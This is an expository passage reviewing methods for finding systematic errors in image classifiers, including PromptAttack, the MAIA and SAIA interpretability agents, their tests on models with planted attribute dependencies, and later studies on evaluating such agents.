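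*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, which instead works through a list of conditions. For minivans, the list covered the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. PromptAttack tried 1,230 of them, chosen so that every set of values for any three properties appeared at least once. Stable Diffusion drew 16 pictures of each. PromptAttack then ranked the combinations by the median probability that the classifier gave to a wrong label, so that a few badly drawn pictures wouldn't distort the ranking.

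One of the worst combinations was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The network ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows, although changing only one of the properties didn't mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest this is because snowplows are more often orange and in the snow, and a view from behind doesn't show that the minivan has no plow.

The label would have been correct if the generator had drawn actual snowplows. The team argues that it didn't, because another network, ConvNeXt-B, made the mistake on only 1% of the pictures, compared with 25% for the older VGG16. But on 16 real photos that matched the description, ConvNeXt-B made it six times and VGG16 eight times. So the failure occurs on real photos, but the generated pictures greatly exaggerated the difference between the two networks. To attribute the errors on the photos to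 this combination, we would also need the networks' error rates on ordinary photos of minivans.

To measure PromptAttack's hit rate, the team built a car-versus-truck classifier from CLIP and planted a fault in it. They added phrases such as "an image of a red car" and "an image of a car with forest background", and made any picture that matched all the added phrases count towards "truck". This takes fewer resources than planting slices in the training data, as Domino's benchmark did, and gives more direct control over the fault. The team planted faults for 20 of the 100 possible combinations of colour, background and type of car. With at least 16 pictures per combination, PromptAttack ranked the planted one close to first.

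The planted combination was always on PromptAttack's list, which made the test easier. Results were also much worse with two newer versions of the image generator, Stable Diffusion, than with version 1.5. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the newer versions following prompts less faithfully.

### An agent that chooses its own experiments

Generating pictures in bulk takes a lot of computation. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million pictures to measure how rarely the network mistook ordinary Persian cats for snow leopards. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reduces the computation with a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose which prompts to try next.

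An agent can make this choice by reading the results. MAIA, a 2024 system from MIT, was an early agent of this kind for vision models. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* says that MAIA proposes hypotheses, designs experiments and refines its answer, whereas earlier tools label a model's parts in a single pass.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, extended MAIA into SAIA, which also checks its own conclusions. (This isn't the Li team that studied small pneumothoraces.) The user gives SAIA a classifier and an object, such as a suit. The agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes short programs that can do the following:

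- find the 15 ImageNet pictures to which the classifier gives the highest scores
- generate a picture from a prompt
- edit an existing picture
- describe what several pictures have in common
- read the classifier's score for any picture

The agent lists possible explanations for the scores, tests them, revises the list and states a conclusion. To check the conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes 20 picture prompts, ten for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for pictures that should score low. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent receives the pictures with their scores and begins another round. It may take up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. A full run of ten rounds costs about $3.

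In an example on the team's poster, SAIA first concluded that a suit detector relied on corporate settings. But in the check, some pictures of corporate settings scored low and some other pictures scored high. The agent then compared men with women and concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. This time, the pictures shown from the high group scored 0.65 to 0.75 and those from the low group scored 0.17 to 0.27.

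### Test models with a known cause

The suit detector was one of 130 models that Li and colleagues built to test SAIA. Each combines two existing networks, one that finds the object and one that detects whether the picture has a chosen attribute. The 18 kinds of attribute include colours, materials, settings, the state of the object (such as a vase with flowers in it), and the age or gender of the person with the object.

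Let $O(x)$ be the detector's score for picture $x$. If the object is absent, the model returns a random number between 0 and 0.1. If the object is present, the model's score is

$$C(x)=\begin{cases}O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present,}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if the attribute is missing.}\end{cases}$$

The discount $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model depends on the attribute, but the paper defines it inconsistently. The main text calls $\alpha$ the factor that multiplies the score and also says that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger dependency, and these can't both be true. An appendix labels $\alpha=1$ "no discount", although it reports that accuracy collapses as $\alpha$ rises above 0.5. The formula above comes from the poster by Li and colleagues and fits the results. With $\alpha=0.9$, a bird that would score 0.8 on a beach scores 0.08 elsewhere, no more than a picture without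 a bird. With $\alpha=0.5$, it scores 0.4.

The main measure is the *predictiveness score*. Given a description of what the model relies on, the researchers generate ten pictures that the model should score high and ten that it should score low. The predictiveness score is the fraction of the twenty that the model scores as expected. If it scores nine of the first ten high and seven of the second ten low, the result is 16/20, or 0.8. A description unrelated to the model's behaviour would get about 0.5.

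SAIA had a higher average score than three other methods, and its average rose over the rounds towards the score of the true descriptions. The first method only described the highest-scoring pictures. The second was an agent like MAIA, with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no self-check. The third ran ten such agents and kept the description with the best predictiveness score. Since SAIA also beat the third method, its advantage doesn't come merely from making several attempts and choosing the best.

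Even so, this measure favours SAIA, which revises its descriptions until they do well on a very similar test. The team also asked GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the true one. For strong dependencies, it preferred SAIA's description to those of the other methods 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no difference.

### Two causes at once

Li and colleagues built ten more models that each depended on two attributes. Five gave a high score only when both attributes were present, and the other five when either was present. SAIA identified both attributes in four of the first five models (80%) and one of the other five (20%). The agent without a self-check never identified both. With only five models in each group, the 95% intervals are wide (28% to 99% and 1% to 72%).

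Still, there is a good reason to expect the second kind to be harder. Suppose a bench detector depends on wood and on a beach, with $\alpha=0.9$ and a detector score of 0.8 for every picture:

| Picture | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wooden bench, beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wooden bench, city | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal bench, beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal bench, city | 0.08 | 0.08 |

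An experimenter who starts with the wooden bench on the beach and changes one attribute at a time will see both effects if the model needs both attributes. If either attribute is enough on its own, neither change affects the score, and the experimenter may conclude that neither attribute matters. In that case, starting with the metal bench in the city and adding one attribute at a time would reveal both effects.

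SAIA found neither attribute in three of the four failures, so the team's suggestion that it stops searching after finding one explains only the other failure. A more likely reason, given in the appendix, is that SAIA settled on something that often accompanies the true attributes. For the bench model, it answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so the answer predicts some of the scores without naming either cause.

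### How close planted causes are to real ones

In tests on 130 models, SAIA often identified a single attribute that controlled a model's score, without anyone listing the attribute beforehand. These tests provide stronger evidence than agreement with a person's opinion because the researchers built the cause into each model.

However, the planted causes are simpler than many learned ones. For most of the models, the researchers defined the attribute with a phrase, so the cause was certain to have a short description. Each attribute also switches the score between two levels, while a trained network may respond gradually, combine many weak cues or use something that nobody has a word for. The driving classifier from the GIFT experiments is a more realistic test because its designers trained the fault into it. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to benchmarks for slice discovery,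 arguing that artificial correlations don't capture the complexity of real failures.

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two ordinary models. It concluded, for example, that CLIP recognises teachers partly by a classroom, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, responds more strongly to pedestrians who walk across the street in side view. The team then chose real photos with and without each reported attribute. The table gives the average scores:

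| Model and object | Generated, with | Generated, without | Real, with | Real, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction on real photos, which is encouraging, but their sizes don't match well. The difference for wine glasses almost disappears, while the one for bikers grows from 0.03 to 0.15. The comparison on real photos also relies on collected images, so it has the usual confounders. For example, photos without a street crossing may show pedestrians who are farther away.

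### Confidence scores are not errors

SAIA explains why a classifier's confidence rises and falls, which doesn't necessarily explain its mistakes. Suppose a classifier gives boats a score of 0.95 by day and 0.80 at night, and reports a boat whenever the score exceeds 0.5. SAIA could correctly find that the score depends on daylight, even though the classifier recognises every boat. To explain errors, a developer would have to give the agent pictures with known labels and ask what changes the error rate.

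SAIA's ability to find blur or low contrast is untested. Its instructions mention lighting and image quality as possible causes, but none of the 130 models depends on image quality. The search may also be poorly suited to such causes, because one of its main sources of ideas is the highest-scoring pictures. If a classifier fails on blurry pictures, its highest-scoring pictures will be sharp. A description of what they have in common is unlikely to mention sharpness, since most photos are sharp.

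### What the self-check can miss

The self-check compares separately generated pictures with and without the attribute. The prompts vary the other content, so unrelated differences should roughly average out over enough pictures, but differences that go with the attribute won't. For example, a generated teacher in a classroom may usually stand at a board in front of children, while a teacher elsewhere may not. If CLIP responds to the board, the conclusion "relies on classroom settings" will still pass the check. Editing the same picture to add or remove the attribute would be a stricter check, although edits have their own side effects.

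Repeated rounds, like a search through many phrases, also give a wrong conclusion more chances to pass by luck. If each picture has an even chance of scoring as predicted, there is a 19% chance that at least one of ten unrelated descriptions is right for 15 or more of its 20 pictures. The final description therefore needs its own test on new pictures.

Li and colleagues tested how SAIA performs with a faulty image generator. In one experiment, they replaced half of the generator's prompts with blank ones, producing pictures unrelated to the planned test. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of these cases, and either changed its approach or ignored the wrong pictures. In another experiment, they studied a tie detector that depended on a man wearing the tie, and varied how often the generator drew "a person" as a man. SAIA found the dependency every time, but needed more rounds when the generator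 drew mostly men, because it had fewer pictures of women for comparison.

The agent's assumptions can also bias its search. Some of the 130 models had dependencies that run against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons on men. SAIA's descriptions of these models scored lower on predictiveness than those of models that follow stereotypes, though the scores still improved from round to round. The team thinks the language model's assumptions limit which hypotheses it proposes and bias it toward confirming them. The image generator may also contribute, because it learned from similar associations, and the scores alone can't separate the two influences.

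### Do stronger models help?

SAIA's results come from a language model released in 2024, and a newer one might do better. The evidence on this from 2026 is mixed and comes mostly from agents that study language models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that more capable agents make their hypotheses more precise as they refine them, while weaker agents may fail to improve theirs.

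Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found no consistent benefit from letting the agent choose its experiments. Three members of the SAIA team took part in the study. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 ran about 14 experiments per component to explain what certain components of language models do, in six tasks that other researchers had already analysed. The researchers also gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass. The two approaches matched the published explanations about equally well.

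One difficulty is that Opus 4.1 already knew some of the answers. When the researchers asked it directly, it recited the published explanation for one of the tasks, although during its analysis it had never mentioned recognising the task. For other tasks, it could guess plausible explanations without running an experiment. Some of the published explanations were doubtful, so the agent wasn't always wrong when it disagreed with them.

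Work on vision models has moved in other directions. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs MAIA on small models that fit on a local computer and uses it to name visual concepts inside a network. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to repeatedly refine explanations of single neurons in vision models. Both describe what parts of a network respond to, so neither measures progress at explaining errors.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) comes closer to the problem of error slices. It varies visual features inside an image generator to find irrelevant ones that affect a classifier. Two networks with similar accuracy relied on different irrelevant features, one on broad, low-level cues and the other on finer details. Retraining a face classifier on repaired examples raised its accuracy on generated borderline cases from 93.5% to 100%, but its accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed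 at 99.7%, so the gain is clear only on generated images.

Prior knowledge could also distort an evaluation involving image classifiers. Researchers have written about chest drains since 2019, so an agent that examines a pneumothorax classifier might name drains as the cause without learning anything from its experiments. Planted faults that run against common expectations make such guessing less useful.

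Haklay and colleagues also ran a more direct test by mixing the experimental results with shuffled ones. On the task that Opus 4.1 had memorised, the agent's explanations became much worse once the shuffled results exceeded about 70% of the mixture, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. A developer could similarly shuffle the classifier's scores among the pictures before the agent sees them. If the agent still answers "chest drains", its answer doesn't depend on the experiments.
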